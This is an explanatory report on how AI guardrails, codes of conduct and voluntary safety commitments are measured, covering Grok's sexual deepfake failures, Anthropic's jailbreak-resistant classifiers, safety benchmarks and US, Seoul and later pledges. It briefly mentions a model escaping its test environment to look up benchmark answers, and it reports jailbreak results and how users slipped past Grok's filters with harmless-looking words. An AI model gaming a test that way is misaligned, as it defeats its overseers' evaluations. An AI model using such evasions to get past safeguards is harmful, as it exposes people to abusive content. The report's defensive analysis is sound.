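# Guardrails, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments in AI safety: what they measure and what they leave unmeasured

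## What are guardrails, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments?

Guardrails, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments are three ways to limit harm from AI products, and none is in itself a law. A guardrail is a technical safeguard that limits what a product will do, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. A code of conduct, which some governments call a code of practice, is a written set of expected practices that a public body or an industry draws up and that companies may sign or follow. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by named companies to do specified things. Governments turned to codes and commitments soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A Government of Canada *Question Period Note* traces that country's code to the worry that followed the launch.

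| | Technical guardrail | Code of conduct | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company that builds or runs the product | A public body or an industry group, often after consulting companies | The companies, often together with a government |
| Whom it binds | Nobody: it constrains the product | Companies that sign, and only in reputation unless a law refers to the code | The named companies, in reputation only |
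| What it promises | Nothing by itself, though the company may claim that it blocks certain output | That signatories will follow listed practices, such as testing and human oversight | That the companies will take stated steps |
| What follows a breach | The forbidden output appears, and the company may repair the guardrail or withdraw the feature | Usually criticism; legal consequences only where a law gives the code force | Criticism, with no penalty of its own |

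### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Engineers build technical guardrails at several layers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, a 2026 survey, starts with training, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers and penalise the rest until it learns to refuse. Other guardrails are added around the finished model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists NeMo Guardrails, an open-source package that keeps a chatbot from starting on topics its developer has ruled out. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a fairly typical set. Its filters checked requests and results for key words such as "child" and compared images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. In December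 2025 users got round the safeguards with harmless-looking words like "paint" and "floss".

Guardrails can also wrongly block harmless requests, and no general method can prevent both this error and the failure to block forbidden outputs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether each output violates the policy. An algorithm can check outputs against a fixed list of banned words, but no algorithm can decide, for all possible computer code, whether the code would ever delete a file. When a policy is undecidable in this way, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how often real guardrails make errors, so that has to be measured.

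In policy documents, "guardrails" often means practices that a government recommends to companies. In August 2023 Canada proposed *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI*, in which the guardrails were things for people to do, such as testing systems, assessing bias and maintaining human oversight. The government published the final text in September as a Voluntary Code of Conduct. In *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), it said that leading Canadian companies would "adopt responsible guardrails" through the code. The OECD (2026), which keeps a database of AI policies, describes the same document as a "voluntary commitment", so one text has carried all three labels. Australia's government also used "guardrails" for the practices in its voluntary standard of 2024.

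A tester can try out a technical guardrail by typing requests into a product, but somebody has to look inside the company to find out whether it maintains human oversight.

### From promise to law

Codes and commitments range from pure promises to binding law. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is close to a pure promise. Seven companies undertook, among other things, to have their systems tested inside and outside the company before release, but the text includes no penalty and does not specify what test result should stop a release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also close to a pure promise. President Trump called it "morally binding", though *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line from the accord about possibly turning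 its steps into law "over time".

A code is not necessarily further along this line than a pledge. In a 2022 study for Microsoft, the research institute RAND Europe sorted voluntary schemes into two groups. Labels and certificates set a standard, and an auditor generally checks that it is met. Codes of conduct state requirements or principles that organisations should follow. A signature on a code is therefore weaker evidence than a certificate, unless someone also checks that the signatory follows the code.

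The Canadian government wrote its voluntary code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and more than 30 organisations committed to it. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as the law firm MLT Aikins recounts in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but that code has legal weight because companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

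Legally binding rules do not guarantee a remedy either. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale in the winter of 2025–26, Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, had broken federal privacy law. The commissioner recommended that they suspend the image tool. They declined, though they accepted the other recommendations, and the commissioner cannot force them to comply, as JURIST reported in *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). In November 2026 two US attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over the images, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

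AI companies have also developed a more detailed kind of promise, called a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if a model has them. The company writes the framework and can revise it. *Published company policies*, an index by the AI evaluator METR, lists versions of Anthropic's framework from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

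### Four levels of measurement

An instrument can do well or badly at four levels, whatever its legal standing. The first is the promise, which is what someone commits to do in the text. A process measure records whether a step took place, an output measure counts what the product or platform does, and an outcome measure estimates the harm that occurs in the world. For AI-generated sexual images of real people, the promise is a pledge to prevent such images, the process measure is whether the company ran a test before release, the output measure is the share of requests for such images that the product refuses, and the outcome measure is the number of people depicted without their consent.

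The White House (2024) announced in September of that year that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to stress-test their models repeatedly during development to guard against producing image-based sexual abuse. They also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". A company that leaves the images in can say that removal was not appropriate, and no outsider could prove a breach. xAI did not sign the pledge, but its own acceptable use policy forbade users to depict real people "in a pornographic manner".

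xAI and X Corp. had also each carried out a privacy impact assessment, which is a review of a product's risks to people's personal information. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined the contents of both. X Corp. had assessed the image model that Grok received in December 2024, but did not update the assessment for the more capable model of July 2025 until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general, but had not separately assessed the public account that posts Grok's pictures straight into conversations on X. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. Both companies would have passed a process measure based only on whether an assessment existed.

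In late December 2025, xAI made it easier to edit other people's photographs on X. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of men, women or children over eleven days. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to a total of 4.6 million, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

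xAI and X then tightened the safeguards in January 2026, and reporters tested them. In *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), Reuters described how nine of its staff gave Grok prompts written to resemble real abuse. Malwarebytes, a security company, gives the counts from that test: Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 five days later. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. Of those three companies only OpenAI had signed the 2024 promise to stress-test models against this abuse, so the signature does not separate the products that refused from the one that complied.

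A second output measure gives a figure that looks far better. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture. The researchers could not establish consent in any individual case.

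Grok's failure rate was about 3% or about 67%, depending on the denominator. Reuters got the higher figure by dividing by a small set of abusive requests that its own reporters wrote. Fontana and colleagues got the lower one by dividing by all conversations that ended in an image, most of which were innocent. Refused requests produce no image and so never entered their sample, so the 3% doesn't measure how many abusive requests Grok turned down. Nor can the drop from January's 41% to 3% be credited to the new safeguards, because the newspaper counted sexualised images, whereas the researchers counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for one and got it. The researchers began collecting data only after the safeguards were in place, and they say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

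The companies' own figure was even harder to use. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images made in the separate Grok app.

None of these numbers measures how many people are affected. One person can appear in hundreds of images, and a low failure rate can still produce a large total. A hypothetical product that refused 99% of ten million abusive requests would still make 100,000 pictures. Estimates of how many people are affected come from surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives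 an estimate of at least 1.2 million child victims in one year across 11 countries. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled up the answers by population. Such surveys miss victims who do not know the pictures exist, and those who do know can seldom say which product made them.

Even if one product refused every request for such content, the number of victims might not fall, because people can use other products. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, analysed 24,105 items of such content that users of the forum 4chan posted over 41 days. Openly available models with weak guardrails produced most of it, and most of the targets were not celebrities. The study did not track people from a product that refused them to one that did not, so the size of this effect is unknown. A company's refusal rate cannot show whether the number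 of victims fell, because it covers only the requests that company receives.

### The main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: seven companies make the White House voluntary commitments.
- September 2023: eight more companies join them, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Canada launches its voluntary code for advanced generative AI.
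- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its frontier safety framework.
- October 2023: the G7 countries agree a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four join later, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- September 2024: Australia publishes its voluntary AI safety standard.
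- September 2024: six organisations make the White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

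## What do the test scores of technical guardrails tell us?

A guardrail's test score depends on which requests the testers tried, as Grok's failure rates of 3% and 67% showed. The same is true of the scores that companies publish for their own safeguards. A score may cover all of a product's layers of safeguards or only one.

### How the layers work

Developers can intervene first in the training data. If they remove material on a dangerous subject, the model should be less capable in it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as its training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises at a later stage. It removed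 both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model, trained on filtered data, with a version trained on the full data. The test required each model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

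Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Developers rarely publish comparisons with and without a safeguard, so this one is useful, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

Refusal training, the next layer, leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline certain requests. Models can learn to refuse too broadly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that a model may refuse because of the word "kill". When developers strengthen the training to make the model refuse more harmful requests, it often refuses more harmless ones like this too.

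A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that never responds to the user. An input classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and an output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it. When a score passes a threshold set by the developer, the product blocks the request or cuts the answer off.

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many sample requests and answers, then translates them and rewrites them in many styles. The classifiers learn from these labelled samples. To cover a new danger, the company changes the list and retrains the classifiers.

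The last layer is monitoring accounts over time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a company can look for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and fix any weaknesses it finds in the classifiers. Test scores usually leave this layer out. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its system, it did not change the classifiers during the test, although it could have in normal operation.

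### Two error rates that pull against each other

Testers describe a guardrail with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that succeed in getting forbidden output. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

A classifier's attack success rate and false refusal rate both depend on its threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Because a product that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, an attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

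A model that refuses nothing has a perfect false refusal rate. To help catch such models, *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how 19 models respond to 141 biology research prompts, adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse. It puts each of these to each model five times, for 1,425 calls in all. The paper argues that the refusal rate alone misranks models. A model with few refusals may be good at distinguishing research from misuse, or its safeguards may simply be weak, and the extra prompts help to tell which. The benchmark also counts a block by a provider's outer filter as a refusal, so it scores the model and filter together, as a researcher would encounter them.

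### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of one guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first describes a test of a prototype that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

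The participants tried to get ten questions answered. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product in general use.

Anthropic then built a lighter version that covered chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, which an average over all users does not show.

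These results belong to different systems. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack also refused 44% of traffic. The version with few false refusals was first tested on automated prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic opened it to the public for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and counted 339 serious participants, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

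The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of system. Sharma and colleagues also tested several set-ups on a sample of the prompts that people had written against the prototype. With refusal training alone, only about 14% succeeded, compared with 86% of the machine-written prompts. Even a model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16%, probably because the participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks in both tests, but the resulting rates of 4.4% and 0.5% depend on the attacks used.

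The scores are also uncertain because of how the answers were graded. An AI model awarded points for each dangerous detail, and the researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the guardrail. Many answers received scores much higher than their usefulness warranted.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe first screens every exchange, using a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that scores the question and answer together. Since the first alarm leads only to a second check, the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Engineers have long used this arrangement, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026),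 a paper on Google's models, traces to a 2001 object-detection system whose first stage rejected most candidates with little computation.

Cunningham's team compared four guardrail designs. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 |
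|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in cost. The final system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence because only one was found. At the rate for the design with two classifiers in sequence, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that two-classifier design after substantial effort. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries have fallen by 87% since the first generation, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, at the thresholds the researchers chose for the comparison, refusals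 fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%.

### A public benchmark and its grades

Anthropic tested its own product with its own questions, so readers cannot compare its figures with those of other companies. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, gives chatbots from different companies the same test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of this test, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice, with 1,000 prompts for each. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, and it offers a second set of the same size for practice. A panel of AI models marks each response as a violation or not, and people check a small share of the marks.

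The percentage of responses that are violations then determines the grade. "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system's violation rate with a reference rate, which is the worse of the two best scores among small open models. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is higher than that but less than three times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate.

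Relative grades can sound better to buyers than the rates behind them. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades systems on the same scale for plain prompts and for prompts with attack techniques added. On that scale, "Good" covers systems that give violating responses to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts. The panel of AI models that judges the responses tends to mark too many as violations, so the true rates are probably lower.

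None of the 39 systems in that test earned an "Excellent", with or without the attacks. Under attack, 29 of them dropped by one grade and six by two. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems, so nobody can use the results to choose a product or to check a particular company's promise.

A model can also have a low violation rate because it misunderstands the requests. Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models looked safe for this reason in a pilot test with pictures. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) collects ways a benchmark can create such a false sense of safety, starting from problems that the MLCommons team had found in an earlier version of its own test.

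### What small error rates become at scale

An attacker can keep trying, so even a low success rate per attempt can make an eventual success likely. If each attempt independently has a 4.4% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.956^50, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 89%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A classifier tends to give similar prompts similar scores, so an attacker who repeats a failed approach may fail every time. In the extreme case, 4.4% of approaches always work and the rest never do, so 50 tries with one approach still have only a 4.4% chance of success. A company that monitors accounts can also close the attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt.

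But attackers learn from their failures and copy each other's successes. The public test of 2025 had no winner for five days and then four in the next two, which looks more like learning than a constant chance of success per attempt. Questions also differ in difficulty. In the earlier paid programme, attackers got an answer to the hardest of the ten questions in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30.

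One success may also be of little use to someone who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues show this with a simple model, which they call illustrative, of a scientific process with many steps. Based on their most successful participant's record, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step process would then be 0.6%. The model also assumes that the steps are independent, which favours the defender, because a single universal jailbreak could unlock all ten.

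False alarms become a problem at scale too. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day the filter catches 9,500 harmful messages and misses 500. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured in 2026, the same service would still have about half a million false alarms a day. That rate includes every query the system would have refused, harmful or not, but if harmful queries are as rare as in this example, nearly all of the refused ones were harmless.

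This ratio limits what a company can do with a flag. Blocking one answer is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but reporting people to the police after a single flag would be a mistake 99 times in 100. Human review of every flag would be expensive, because at one minute each, the million flags would occupy about 2,100 people for eight hours a day. Companies can instead look for accounts with many flags. But some harmless users also get many flags. A chemist who asks about chemistry all day will set off a chemical-weapons filter more often than other people.

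### What the scores leave out

Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert attacker who adapted would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate" than they measured with their benchmark.

AILuminate also marks only one response to one prompt, while people talk to chatbots at length. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over a longer conversation and found that their success rates differed by 55 percentage points for one model. Neither kind of attack was always more successful, so adding a fixed amount to a single-prompt score would not correct it. Safety tests also leave out most languages. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's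 more than 7,000 languages, and developers seldom do safety training in languages other than English.

Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and did not establish how well classifiers work in other settings. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can do damage even when nobody makes a forbidden request. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. An attack success rate does not measure such events because they involve no attack.

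Classifiers and account monitoring normally run on the company's own servers, so they do not protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which the company cannot recall. Those copies keep only the safeguards trained into the model, so training data is one of the few places where an open-weight developer like Moonshot can intervene. A high score for an open-weight model tested behind its developer's filters is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on someone else's computer.

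When one product refuses a request, people can turn to another, as they can for sexual images. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

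Finally, none of these scores measures harm. In Anthropic's tests, the graders compared each answer with an unguarded model's, and they struggled to distinguish general knowledge from information that would really help someone build a weapon. An attacker would have to try following an answer to learn whether it was right.

### The case for guardrails

Nobody measures codes of conduct or voluntary commitments nearly as closely as technical guardrails. Anthropic and Moonshot could each measure how a system behaved with and without the safeguard. To measure the effect of a pledge in the same way, a researcher would need to know how the company would have behaved if it had not signed.

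They can also argue that a guardrail is useful if it makes attacks harder, even when some still succeed. Anthropic says that jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find. In the 2026 tests, universal attacks on the rebuilt 2025 design took 27 hours to find on average, and the only one found against the single combined classifier took 100 hours. Successful attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of very difficult science questions, one kind of attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

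FAR.AI's estimates express the attacker's effort in dollars, which lets readers compare companies. They measure the work of finding an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, the range from $58 to more than $14,000 is too wide for the method alone to explain. A higher cost may stop someone who needs the abilities of that particular model, but not someone who can do the same damage with the model that costs $58 to attack.

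## What have companies promised in voluntary commitments?

What counts as breaking a voluntary commitment depends largely on its main verb. A company that promises to "publish" a report on each new model has failed if no report appears, but one that promises to "work toward" sharing information can hardly fail, since a few meetings a year would meet the commitment. A company may also break a clear promise about security without anyone outside learning of it, for example by letting too many employees copy its most valuable model.

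### The eight White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* list eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust.

| What companies promised | Main verb | Level | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find faults (red-teaming) | "commit to" | Process | Only if the company reports no such tests |
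| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | "work toward" | Process | Only on one point: whether the company belongs to a forum for this |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model | "invest in" | Process | Rarely, unless the weights leak |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | "incent" | Process | Yes: a reward scheme exists or it does not |
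| Mark AI-made pictures and sound | "develop and deploy" | Output | Partly, but there is no date |
| Report what models can and cannot do | "publicly report" | Process | Yes, if no report appears |
| Study risks to society | "prioritize" | Process | No |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | "develop and deploy" | Process | No |

The reporting promise is one of the easiest to break. It commits the company to publish, for each significant new public model, its safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A missing report is easy to notice, but it is harder to object to a thin one. Companies need to include tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible" to disclose them, so a company can leave out an alarming result and cite safety. Sometimes that would be right, because a detailed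 account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. Readers cannot tell whether the company left something out for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

Only the promise about images and audio concerns what a product puts out. Companies agreed to mark such content, for example with a watermark that identifies the service or model, and to offer a tool that detects content from their own systems. A tester could measure output by generating 1,000 images, running the tool on them and counting how many it detects. But the companies set no minimum detection rate and promised only that the marking would be "robust". They also limited the promise to systems introduced after the watermark is developed and set no date for developing it, so a company could spend years on its watermark without breaking the promise.

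Companies promised to red-team every major public release in scope, giving "significant attention" to subjects including weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that found its new model could copy itself onto other computers, and released it the next day, would still have kept this promise, because it promised only to test the model. It would also have promised to report publicly on the tests, with the exception just described.

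The security promise includes specific measures, although it is worded as a promise to "invest in" security. Companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. An auditor could quickly check the first measure using access records, but the commitments don't require companies to share those records with an auditor.

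The last two promises would be hard to break. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, but the promise sets no minimum size or budget. The eighth mentions outcomes such as early cancer detection and climate change mitigation, but companies promised only to support research and development toward them. Most AI companies would do that anyway, because they hope to sell the results.

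The scope clause narrows several promises. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful" than the company's current most advanced model. The company judges this for itself, and the commitments name no test. A small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task could fall outside the scope. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the date of signing, nearly every later flagship model is in scope, and eventually many cheap ones. If it refers to the date of each release, a company has to red-team and report on only those models that are more powerful than its previous best.

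The companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. They set no expiry date and named nobody to decide when that condition has been met. None of the eight promises includes a number, a deadline or a limit on harm.

### Seoul's thresholds and later pledges in China and India

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds in advance at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and to explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds. Each also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Neither the 2023 list nor the White House accord of 2026 includes a promise to hold a model back.

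The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check on that date whether a framework existed and whether it contained thresholds.

The harder promise, to stay below the thresholds, depends on where each company sets them. One company might call a model intolerable if it gives a novice real help with a known biological weapon, while another might do so only if the model helps an expert design a new one. The second company could then release a model that helps the novice but not the expert, while the first would have to withhold it, and both would keep their promise. Each company also judges whether its own safeguards have brought the risk back below the threshold. A company might decide that a classifier with a 4% attack success rate is enough, and the Seoul text contains no figure that would rule this out.

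The Seoul commitments are thus structured as an outcome standard, with a limit and a consequence for exceeding it, but each company sets its own limit. Companies may also keep details private if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. An outsider who suspects that a company has crossed its own threshold may therefore be unable to see the test results that would show whether it has.

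Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. These promises are close to those on the 2023 White House list. They don't include thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments, so a company can keep all of them whatever the results of its tests.

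At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made narrower promises. They agreed to improve tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures, and to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for jobs and skills. More testing outside English would help with a weakness in safety benchmarks, but companies can keep the testing promise whatever their models score. The data-sharing promise concerns the economy more than safety.

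Governments at the summit also moved toward promises of this kind. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration focused heavily on safety. The New Delhi Declaration instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation, according to MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology.

### The White House accord of September 2026

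In August 2026 a meeting between the White House and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies produced a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The government did not publish the rules (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether companies follow them.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the next agreement with executives of six companies: Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump then posted it on Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement has about one page of terms and one page of signatures.

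Mascellino calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but both describe a document with the same date, signatories and terms. The signed text uses the second name as its title, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency story that reproduces much of the wording. The first name reflects the administration's new vocabulary. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced.

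The companies agreed on four layers of "controls and audits". The first layer is internal controls. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release. This monitoring covers areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to make sure that its models do not hack or otherwise get into technical systems in unintended ways.

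The other three layers check the first. An internal team confirms that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The main additions to the 2023 list are the audit and the board committee. The outside experts of 2023 were to attack a company's models, while the auditor of 2026 has to check whether the company's controls work. The board committee makes identifiable directors responsible for what the auditor finds. The accord does not cover watermarks, rewards for reporting flaws or public reports on new models. Those promises still stand for the companies that made them in 2023, because no US regulations have replaced them,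 but xAI never made them because it did not join the 2023 commitments.

News reports differ on how strong the wording is. Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the four layers, while webindia123 uses "must" and "mandates", which are the news agency's own words. "Should" alone would only be advice, but the signatories went a little further at the end of the document, declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would break that commitment, but it would not break any law or face a penalty under the accord.

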